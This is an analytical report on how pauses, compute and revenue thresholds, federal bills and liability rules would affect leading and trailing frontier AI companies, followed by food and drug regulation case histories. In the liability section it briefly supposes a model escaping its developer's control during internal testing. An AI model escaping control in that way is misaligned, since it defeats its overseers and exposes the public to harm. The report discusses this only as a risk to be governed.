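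A joint pause can last longer, though, because a leader that pauses alone for more than a year loses its lead. If both countries pause for two years, the chance of catastrophe falls to 7%, assuming that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance is 79%.

During a pause on new research, the follower may still copy what the leader already knows, through published papers, staff who change jobs or theft. In the example, a follower that makes more than 0.6 months' worth of progress during a six-month common pause ends up with a higher profit rate than if nobody had paused.

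Gan assumes that a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. It would take 12 months to catch a halted leader, twice its original lag, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. In a simplified version of Gan's formula applied to the example, this slowdown lowers the follower's profit rate after six months of a leader-only pause from 1.06 to 0.88. If both firms stop their own research but the follower can go on copying, its rate is 0.81, compared with 0.62 without a pause. A follower that depends on copying therefore gains less from a leader-only pause, but may gain a good deal from a common one.

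Companies can keep buying chips and building data centres while development is paused. Even if the leader and the follower build at the same rate, the leader's advantage amounts to fewer months when the race restarts, because each development step then takes less time. In Gan's scenario, where computing power doubles every six months, the time a follower would need to catch a leader that stood still falls from 12 months at the start of a common pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

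The follower in the example profits only if the pause lets it build more than it otherwise would. Suppose it spends its training budget on data centres during the pause and then develops 20% faster than before, while the leader's speed is unchanged. From three months after the restart, its profit rate is higher than it would have been with no pause. If the data centres would have opened anyway, the pause still costs it 6%.

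If the leader obeys a common pause and the follower secretly races, they end up level, as they would under a leader-only pause. The follower would gain by cheating at just over a tenth of its normal speed. But the leader can also cheat, and if it alone does, the follower's profit rate falls to 0.34, the worst result in the table. A follower should welcome a common pause without inspections only if it expects to cheat more effectively than the leader.

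Imperfect inspections can change this. With the payoffs Gan chose, a 32% chance of catching a cheating follower in time is enough to deter it, because a caught follower ends up back in the race. But as computing power grows, inspectors have less time, so the same deterrence takes more resources.

A competitor outside the agreement can keep developing AI without breaking it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and that this probably requires international coordination.

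### How much a common rule would slow the race

A common rule may make the race much longer without much changing who is ahead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs going through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months. If a common rule instead sets the same research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. This rule nearly halts capability research, allowing it only 0.06% of computing power.

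In this model, labs race because each counts only a third of the risk that its own speed adds, and because each hopes to win a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever finishes early. Gan measures both incentives by how much risk an extra month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, this threshold is 0.25% a month, which reflects ordinary impatience. For a racing lab it is 8.3%, and 7.5 percentage points of that come from the contest for the prize.

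The contest's share of the extra danger depends on which of the two causes one removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes 39%. The average of the two is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe from racing is 25% instead of 75%.

One lab's restraint reduces the chance of catastrophe only about a quarter as much as the common rule does. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. The White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, doesn't slow the race in Gan's model because it sets no limit on speed.

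Gan's numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The labs start even, so the model doesn't directly cover a trailing firm. But its formula for the prize suggests that a lab finishing six months after two rivals that finish together would win about 24% of the time, instead of a third. A rule that delayed all three by the same number of months wouldn't change those odds, because they depend only on the differences between finishing dates.

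If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so the race would also slow to the same pace as under the common rule. A trailing lab would have another reason to like this, because it would catch up at once. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a rule much like Gan's. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, subject to audit, and could use at most 15% of it for capability research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the rule would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The cap is the same for every company, but it could hurt a trailing company more than the leader, because a company with few customers has less use for the computing power it must take out of research.

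Slowing research also delays a lab less than one might expect. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which uses the same scenario, a lab that halves its research share finishes about four months late, compared with 7.5 months if its computing power weren't growing.

### Does a smaller lead make the race safer?

An early model suggests that rules that let the follower catch up are dangerous because they shrink the leader's lead. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team chooses once how much safety to give up for speed. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's chance of avoiding disaster equals its lead over the second team divided by their "enmity", a number from 0 to 1 for how much a team minds losing to another. At the maximum enmity of 1, a lead of 0.5 means a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead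 of 0.1 means 90%. Similarly, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 model of two states, the frontrunner can pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners.

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model can slow down together once they are level. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model cannot, because they choose only once and so have no way to reward another team's restraint. This also helps explain why knowing more about rivals generally raises the danger in the 2013 model, while hidden capabilities undermine pacing in the 2026 one. The later model fits AI companies better because they can respond to each other over several years, but close to a decisive finish they may have no time left to respond.

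Regulation can help or hurt, depending on the risk. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated developers who copy whichever strategy pays best, either taking safety precautions or skipping them to go faster. In one case, the prize is close and skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If the chance of a disastrous setback is above 78%, developers choose safety without regulation. Below 33%, they do better by taking the risk, and regulation makes them worse off. Regulation helps only between those figures, where developers would otherwise drift into unsafe behaviour that leaves them all worse off. But these results count only the developers' payoffs, and harm to outsiders could justify regulation at a much lower risk.

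Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, added regulators who slow down any developer they catch skipping precautions. This rule penalises companies for carelessness rather than for being ahead, so a trailing company can count on gaining from it only if it is more careful than the leader.

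## Legal texts: which AI companies thresholds and liability rules reach

Whether laws on advanced AI cover a company depends mostly on its revenue and how much computing power it uses to train a model. Both are rough measures of whether the company is ahead, but it can know them before its model harms anyone.

Computing power is measured by the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters (adjustable values) active at each step and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the same year, uses 37 billion parameters at each step and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth as many.

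### The lines in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A company whose model crosses this threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its capabilities or its number of business users. Companies must test models in this category, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it.

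California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing power to train, along with some modified versions of them. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), developers would have needed risk assessments, safeguards and outside audits, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones it covered.

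State legislators then shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds one based on revenue. Any company that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". It must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only large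 frontier developers face the law's fines, which are at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that in both states, revenue matters only in deciding whether a developer counts as "large".

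Using revenue as the threshold matters for trailing companies that spend heavily before they sell anything. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Even if such a laboratory trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, it would avoid most of the duties in both states. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed instead set a threshold of $100 million in spending on computing power, which would probably have covered such a laboratory.

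### Which companies are above the lines

The table shows where nine developers probably stand at the end of 2026. Leading companies rarely publish their training compute, so the compute columns are estimates. The revenue column gives 2025 figures, which determine which companies are "large" in 2026.

| Company | EU: 10²⁵ operations | California and New York: 10²⁶ operations | California and New York: $500 million revenue |
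|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Above | Above | Above |
| OpenAI | Above | Above | Above |
| Anthropic | Above | Above | Above |
| xAI | Above | Above | Above, with affiliates |
| Meta | Above | Probably above | Above |
| Alibaba | Probably above | Uncertain | Above |
| Mistral | Probably above | Uncertain | Below |
| DeepSeek | Uncertain | Probably below | Uncertain |
| Moonshot AI | Uncertain | Probably below | Probably below |

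The first five rows fit the count of "roughly five frontier labs" in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). These companies compete with each other, and neither state law gives relief to whichever is second or third. The laws' exemptions mainly help companies much further back, such as Mistral in France. DeepSeek's V3 (2024) and Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) would each have needed roughly 30 times as much computing power to reach 10²⁶.

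When Elon Musk signed the pause letter, his company xAI had no model. It now exceeds every threshold in the table. Its own AI revenue in 2025 might not have been enough to meet the state laws' revenue threshold, but those laws also count revenue from affiliates, which for xAI include the social network X and the rocket company SpaceX.

### How a fixed line ages

A threshold that at first covers only the leading companies soon covers others too. When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, GPT-4 was one of very few models above it. By the middle of 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models.

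Suppose a trailing company's largest training run takes 10²⁵ operations, and the computing power it uses quadruples each year. Its largest run will pass 10²⁶ operations after about 20 months. If its revenue is $100 million and triples every year, it will pass $500 million in the second year, and the duties of a large developer will begin the January after that. An exemption therefore helps a fast-growing company less than one that expects to stay small, and a company that lobbies for a threshold just above its size may gain only a year or two of advantage.

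More efficient training has the opposite effect because it lets more capable models stay below the line. DeepSeek-V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on common tests with about a sixth of the computing power Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, and it was well below the EU's line. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. If that model is dangerous today, its equivalent in two years will be just as dangerous, but neither state's law will cover it. Trailing companies will be the most likely to build it, because the leaders will have moved on to larger models.

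Falling chip rental prices could also have taken training runs below SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second needs about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. The bill would have covered a training run of that size at $2 an hour, when it costs about $139 million, but not at $1.40 an hour, when it costs about $97 million.

Legislators can provide for thresholds and definitions to be updated. The European Commission can change the EU AI Act's threshold without new legislation, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether SB 53's definitions need updating. But each update gives leading and trailing companies another chance to lobby over whom the rule binds.

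### The federal bills of late 2026

Congress has not enacted any comparable law. In June 2026, ArcaMax reported, House members circulated a draft, the Great American AI Act, that placed its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. Replacing several state rules with one national rule could save a small company more, relative to its revenue, than it would save a leader, because each extra set of paperwork is a fixed cost.

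Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act in July. That version kept the threshold at 10²⁶ operations but based the higher tiers on how much a developer and its affiliates had spent on AI development over the previous 36 months, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says a "large" developer is one with $1 billion of AI spending and $50 million of revenue. A spending test covers an ambitious challenger sooner than a $500 million revenue threshold does, but a laboratory with no sales would still escape because it wouldn't meet the revenue requirement.

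By early December there were three competing proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations of advanced AI, the government could block dangerous models, and states could keep their own stronger laws.

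The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each release of an advanced model and have independent organisations check the models. Licensing delays whichever company is ready to release first. That helps the others if the regulator gets faster with practice, but a backlog would hurt the companies at the end of the queue, which could be the trailing ones. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so it may change the companies' relative positions less than one would expect from its text.

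The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards and would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use or release. The outline that Rep. Sara Jacobs's office published in November also includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor and the only one that deals directly with pacing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities or inputs such as computing power grow, and could enforce those limits.

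A limit on growth can hurt a trailing company even if it is the same for everyone. Suppose the leader trains with 4 × 10²⁶ operations and the follower with 10²⁶. Without a limit, the leader would triple its training compute in a year and the follower would increase its own fivefold, so the leader would go from having 4 times as much as the follower to 2.4 times as much. If both could only double, the leader would still have 4 times as much. A follower would therefore want the limit to apply only above a certain level, or to allow faster growth for companies further behind. CAISI would make those choices after the bill passed, so a trailing company that wanted to slow the leader would have to keep lobbying.

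Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment, although the emergency powers would apply almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem, because AI is advancing so quickly. The delay also makes the bill harder to use against a particular rival. If the leading US companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei has written, none can be confident which will be ahead when the limits begin.

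### Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei published his own outline for legislation on 30 November 2026. By then Anthropic was among the leaders. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable, and names five elements that a law should have:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
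2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test frontier models, and the government can block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

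For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could lengthen. During that time, a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. The rule's effect on competition depends on which model the new one is compared with. If it is compared with the company's own previous model, every company waits after each big improvement, and their ranking stays roughly the same. If it is compared with the best model that any company already uses for research, only the leading company has to wait.

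Suppose a leader finishes a model 90 days before its closest rival finishes an equally capable one. If a rule makes only the leader wait 90 days before using its model for research, both companies can start on the same day. A 60-day wait leaves the leader 30 days ahead. A company in second place could therefore gain a great deal from a small change in how the rule defines which companies must wait.

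Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it kept to this throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects a delay of about two weeks for the first milestone and four weeks for the second.

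Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January. These measures slow Anthropic but not its rivals, which counts against the view that Amodei only wants to burden other companies. However, a company that already waits 14 days and hosts evaluators would have to change less than its rivals if a law required both. Amodei argues for a law on the grounds that one company's defection is enough to endanger the public, and that argument would hold even if the law also suited Anthropic.

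The fifth element could favour the most careful company over the one furthest behind. Lifland contrasts caps on computing power for AI research with Amodei's idea of blocking models that reach certain capabilities "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Under Amodei's idea, a leader with good enough safeguards could carry on. A follower would reach each capability level later and might by then be able to copy safeguards the leader had published.

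Some of Amodei's plan would slow trailing companies but not the leaders. He wants to stop Chinese laboratories from catching up while American ones slow down, so he calls for strong controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, an end to China's remote use of data centres, and better protection of companies' secrets. He also wants a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. American trailing companies learn from the leaders too, so if the crackdown applied to them, they could lose more from it than they gained from the speed limit.

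### What liability costs each company

A liability rule needs no threshold, because a company's bill depends on the harm it does. If a company must pay for all the harm its product causes, its expected damages are

probability of harm per use × cost of the harm × number of uses

A larger liability bill for the leader doesn't show that liability favours the follower. Suppose the leader's model handles a billion sessions a year, the follower's handles 100 million, and one session in 10 million on each causes $1 million of harm. The leader should expect to pay $100 million a year and the follower $10 million, but both pay 10 cents a session. In the two-firm quantity model, the follower gains only if the leader's cost per session rises by more than twice as much as the follower's. If the follower's model caused harm three times as often, the follower would expect to pay $30 million a year, still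 much less than the leader, but its liability cost would be 30 cents a session, three times the leader's.

Some disasters don't depend on how many users a model has. A model might escape its developer's control during internal testing, or a thief might steal it before release. A company with no customers could then cause as much harm as the leading company, and it might not be able to pay for the damage.

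If a company has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If its assets are worth $500 million, it can't lose more than that, so its expected payment is only $5 million. A precaution that costs $20 million and halves the risk would spare the public $50 million in expected harm but save this company only $2.5 million, so the company has no financial reason to take it. A leader that could pay the full $10 billion would save $50 million and would take the precaution. Economists call the smaller company "judgment-proof". For catastrophic risks, liability can favour such a company because it is too small to pay, and may leave the public more exposed to its products than to the leader's.

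Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive to take precautions. If every developer had to insure against the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be $100 million a year, or $50 million for a company that took the precaution. Both companies would then take it. But the smaller one would pay $70 million a year for the premium and the precaution, which might put it out of business and leave the leader with one fewer competitor. This assumes that insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones, and they have little experience of AI disasters to learn from.

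A cap on damages mostly helps companies rich enough to pay more than the cap. With a cap of $1 billion, the leader's expected payment falls from $100 million to $10 million, and the precaution would save it only $5 million, which is less than the precaution costs. The cap changes nothing for the smaller company, which couldn't have paid $1 billion anyway. The EU's 1985 product liability directive let member states cap a producer's total liability, but the new directive does not.

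A safe harbour protects a company from lawsuits if it complies with certain rules. If an audit costing $20 million gave full protection, the leader would save $100 million in expected damages and the smaller company $5 million, so only the leader would buy it. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harm, without a blanket safe harbour, as the way to attach consequences to developers' other duties. It adds that this principle still needs to be turned into a workable standard.

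Amodei also rejects such a safe harbour. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that compliance with AI legislation shouldn't protect companies from liability, and Mowshowitz agrees. But Amodei would hold companies responsible only if they failed to take reasonable care, so a careful leader would owe nothing however many people used its product. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If courts read this as liability without fault, even a careful leader would pay for every such accident, and its rivals could gain if their models caused fewer of them.

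### From the text to its effects

A company's burden also depends on enforcement, which may be stricter for some companies than others. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a requirement for government testing before release works only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to do the testing. If CAISI can examine only a few models thoroughly, it will presumably start with the leaders' models, and a rule that covers every company will in effect apply only to the leaders. California may also find it hard to collect a fine from DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will matter well beyond the state.

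The statutes also don't show what compliance will cost. A company that already has a safety plan can publish it for almost nothing, while a rival without one may have to hire a new department to meet the same requirement.

The wording of these laws is also weaker evidence of lobbying than that of the Texas and Louisiana truck limits, which treated trucks differently depending on whether they competed with the railways. A trailing company with $400 million in revenue would welcome a $500 million threshold, but a legislator it had never lobbied might choose the same figure to spare start-ups the cost of audits.

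## Case histories from food and drugs

Four episodes from US food and drug regulation can be compared by who was behind in the market, who gained, and whether safety improved. In one, distillers who had lost most of their market used safety rules against competitors, and in another, a small drug company did the same. In the other two, the stronger firms gained. Historians and economists wrote about these cases because they are striking, so the cases can't show how common the pattern is.

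### Straight whiskey against blends

Around 1900, American whiskey makers sold two main products. Straight whiskey took its colour and flavour from years in charred oak barrels. Rectified whiskey was mostly neutral spirits, a nearly flavourless alcohol, with burnt sugar and other flavourings added. It was ready in days, so it cost much less. Its makers, called rectifiers or blenders, often mixed in some straight whiskey.

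Makers of straight whiskey were far behind in sales. President William Howard Taft (1909), in *Decision on the Meaning of the Term "Whisky"*, estimated that whiskey made from neutral spirits had held perhaps 75% of the market for thirty years. Scheck (2024), in *Essays on the Political Economy of Regulation*, cites estimates of 50% to 90% for all rectified whiskey.

In 1881 Edmund Taylor, who made Old Taylor, a straight bourbon, got the Kentucky Distillers' Association to seek federal protection from "new process" whiskeys. By 1904 he was exchanging letters with Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist of the US Department of Agriculture, who led the campaign for a national pure food law. In *Wiley and the Whiskey Industry*, High and Coppin (1988) used Wiley's letters to show that straight whiskey makers supported his bill and rectifiers opposed it. Wiley also accepted gifts of whiskey during the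 campaign. High and Coppin conclude that both sides talked about consumers only because it was convenient.

The purity bills would have forced blenders to state on the label what was in the bottle, which suited the makers of straight whiskey. A label costs almost nothing to print, but if it lowers what buyers will pay by 12 cents, it cuts the blender's margin as much as a 12-cent rise in costs would. The models of raising rivals' costs therefore still apply.

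*The Strategic Use of Public Policy* (Wood, 1985) found that many food and drug manufacturers besides the whiskey makers pushed for a federal law, partly to gain an advantage over domestic competitors and partly to sell more in other states and abroad. A law could serve the second aim without anyone else losing. A manufacturer that sold across the country could save money if one federal law replaced many different state laws, and foreign buyers might trust American food more.

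### Did the straight makers get the law passed?

Business support was not enough to pass a law in the 1890s, because most proposals would have hurt another industry. Corn and hog producers backed an 1892 bill that would have hurt sellers of lard mixed with cottonseed oil, and cottonseed oil producers stopped it in the House. By 1900 two groups of baking powder makers were so opposed to each other that any wording of a bill would have antagonised one of them.

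Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, compared the Senate's 1906 vote on the bill that became law with a 1903 vote on whether to consider a similar bill. Allowing for party, ideology and other interests, they estimated that senators from the four states that made straight whiskey were 42 percentage points more likely than others to vote yes in 1903, and 39 points more likely in 1906. Senators from the three blending states were 13 points less likely to vote yes in 1903, but by 1906 the difference had almost disappeared. These estimates are rough because only eight senators represented the straight-whiskey states and only six represented the blending states.

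The share of yes votes rose from 32% to 71% between the votes. The straight makers' influence was about the same both times, so it can't easily explain the rise. Public opinion, however, had changed. In late 1905 *Collier's* magazine exposed the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines, and in 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's meat-packing plants. In the second vote, but not the first, senators were significantly more likely to vote yes if their state had a strong temperance movement, which Law and Libecap use as a measure of organised reformers. By then President Theodore Roosevelt was also pressing Republicans to support the bill. The straight makers were useful allies, but they probably didn't decide the result.

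### What they won

According to the Food and Drug Administration's history *Food Standards and the 1906 Act*, makers of blended whiskey and chemically preserved foods feared that legal definitions would make their products illegal, and sympathetic senators removed all provision for such standards before the bill passed. As a result, the Act did not define whiskey.

Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry, which later became the FDA, enforced the law. In 1907 the government ruled that only straight whiskey could use the plain name "whisky" and that several competing products made from grain had to be labelled "imitation whisky". Coppin and High argue in *The Politics of Purity* (1999) that Wiley enforced the law selectively, rewarding firms that had supported him and penalising those that had opposed him.

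The straight makers kept this advantage for less than three years. The distillers who had lost out asked for a new hearing, and Taft read more than 1,200 pages of evidence. He decided that for a century "whisky" had meant any drinkable spirit distilled from grain. Ageing in charred barrels was an improvement dating only from about the Civil War. Rectifiers could therefore call their product whisky, as long as the label said it came from neutral spirits or was a blend. Straight makers could advertise theirs as "straight" and "aged in wood".

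Taft's rule still helped the straight makers, because sellers had often passed off flavoured spirits as bourbon or rye. It also gave buyers enough information to tell the products apart, without using the word "imitation". The 1907 rule hurt the blenders more but gave buyers little more information. In this case, a policymaker who asked why the trailing side preferred the harsher version would have reached a better rule.

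Law and Libecap conclude that the businesses that had hoped to profit from the Act gained little in the long run. Wiley left the Bureau within a few years of Taft's decision, and his successors were not close to the straight whiskey makers. The Bureau also offered manufacturers technical advice and certified the quality of their products, but the firms that benefited from this were not the ones that had expected the law to hurt their competitors.

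### Did the Act make people safer?

The health case for restricting blended whiskey was weak. Taft found that it contained less fusel oil, a poisonous by-product of distilling, than straight whiskey did, and concluded that the question was "not here one of health". For a Cato Institute article, Macy Scheck and Daniel Smith searched newspapers from 1850 to 1906 and found only 52 deaths and 14 other poisonings from whiskey. A single accident in New York caused 22 of the deaths.

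Newspapers probably missed many cases, especially where the harm was slow. The chemical tests Scheck collected are also less reassuring than that total. Massachusetts health officials tested 60 cheap whiskeys from Boston and found no poisons foreign to whiskey, but New York's Board of Health found a poisonous ingredient in 11 of 16 samples in 1904. Inspectors may have chosen those samples because they suspected them. Some bottles were still dangerous, so a law against adding poisons was reasonable, but reserving the name "whisky" for the barrel-aged kind did nothing to keep poisons out of the bottles.

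The case for the rest of the Act was much stronger. According to *Part I* of the FDA's history of the agency, the Act banned adding harmful ingredients to food and required labels to declare eleven dangerous substances, including alcohol, heroin and cocaine. A mother could now find out that a soothing syrup contained an opiate. Consumers Union credits the Act, its amendments and educational campaigns with helping to prevent new addictions. Opiate addiction declined modestly between its peak in the 1890s and 1914, but the decline may have started before 1906, so it can't all be credited to the Act.

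The Act was hard to enforce. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that it didn't cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress amended it the next year, but the Bureau then had to prove that a manufacturer intended to defraud people, and it lost several cases over dreadful products. Toulin (2019) disputes the Act's reputation as a landmark, arguing that food companies adopted the reformers' language in their advertising while regulators, businesses and reformers were still fighting over what the law required. On balance, the Act probably made food and medicine somewhat safer. The letters in High and Coppin reveal a good deal about the whiskey makers' motives but are poor evidence against provisions on cocaine or rotten meat.

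### Colchicine

Doctors have treated gout with colchicine since 1810. The drug also prevents attacks of familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease that causes repeated fever and pain. By the 2000s several American companies had been selling cheap colchicine tablets for decades without FDA approval, because the drug was older than the approval system. Their tablets had no FDA-approved dosing instructions or warnings about taking them with other drugs, according to FDA's *Colchicine (marketed as Colcrys) Information*.

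In June 2006 the FDA began its Unapproved Drugs Initiative, which aimed to get old unapproved drugs either approved or off the market. The agency said it would do so "without imposing undue burdens on consumers". But as *Addressing the challenge of high-priced prescription drugs* explains, the first company to win approval could receive exclusive rights and then charge what it liked.

URL Pharma, a small company, took the opportunity. In July 2009 the FDA approved its colchicine tablet, Colcrys, for treating gout attacks and familial Mediterranean fever, and in October for preventing gout attacks. URL received three years of exclusivity for gout and seven for the fever, because US law rewards treatments for rare diseases with a longer term. It then sued to get other companies' colchicine off the market. In 2010 the FDA ordered those companies to stop making single-ingredient colchicine tablets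 within 45 days and stop shipping them within 90, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA orders halt to marketing of unapproved single-ingredient oral colchicine*.

The price rose about 54-fold, from 9 cents a tablet to $4.85. For a patient taking one tablet a day, the yearly cost rose from about $33 to about $1,770.

#### What the trials taught

URL's main trial compared two doses of colchicine for acute gout in 184 patients. Doctors had traditionally told patients to keep taking the drug every hour or so until the pain eased or the side effects became too unpleasant. One group took 4.8 mg over six hours, and another took 1.8 mg over one hour. The Rheumatologist, a magazine for specialists, reported that the low dose worked about as well and caused less nausea, diarrhoea and other gut trouble.

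Physicians often discount trials paid for by a drug's manufacturer, but they had less reason to discount this one because it supported taking fewer of URL's tablets. The finding still helped the company by giving the FDA a reason to approve a new label.

The FDA's review also found reports of 169 deaths linked to colchicine taken by mouth. Of these patients, 117 had taken no more than 2 mg a day, a dose within the normal range (Scrip). Many of those who died were also taking drugs that slow the body's removal of colchicine, such as the antibiotic clarithromycin or the blood-pressure drug verapamil. Colcrys came with a warning about these combinations. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, told Drug Topics that without the review, the old standard of care would probably have continued, "to the detriment of patients".

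URL's chief medical officer defended the extent of the company's work in Ullman (2010), *Colcrys Approval Triggers Questions*, saying it had submitted 17 clinical studies, 12 of them on drug interactions. A rheumatologist quoted in Ullman's *Depth of NDA Research Questioned* replied that researchers had already published thousands of articles on colchicine, and that one trial in patients and a few interaction studies did not justify a 50-fold price increase.

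#### Was it worth the price?

Aaron Kesselheim and Daniel Solomon criticised the arrangement in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2010. They judged that approving Colcrys had not meaningfully improved public health, and argued that such rewards should go only to companies whose work substantially benefits patients. *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines*, a review, cites their estimate that the new brand could cost insurance programmes as much as an extra $50 million a year. Harvard Medical School reported that a later study in which Kesselheim took part also found that the approval had not been worth the effort for patients.

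Their criticism of the price is more convincing than any suggestion that doctors learned nothing from the trials. The old treatment for an attack took eight 0.6 mg tablets and cost 72 cents, while the new one took three and cost $14.55. At the old price per tablet, the safer treatment would have cost 27 cents. Patients needed the information on the label, and once URL had produced it, any manufacturer could have supplied the same instructions with its tablets.

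URL's best reply is that somebody had to pay for the studies. None of the other companies had put colchicine through the approval process in all the years they sold it, and they would have had little reason to if competitors could use the results for free. But the reward didn't have to be this large to cover the studies. The FDA or a public health agency could have commissioned the main trial, or Congress could have offered URL a fixed payment.

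Some patients may have been worse off medically as well as financially. People with familial Mediterranean fever take colchicine for life, and Jagger and McGonagle (2013) reported in *Colchicine brand switching in FMF patients* that the sudden change of brands caused a "therapeutic crisis" because patients responded differently to different brands. That is a short conference report, so it doesn't establish how many people had trouble. The warnings and lower dose presumably prevented some deaths and much suffering, although the number can't be determined from the 169 reports.

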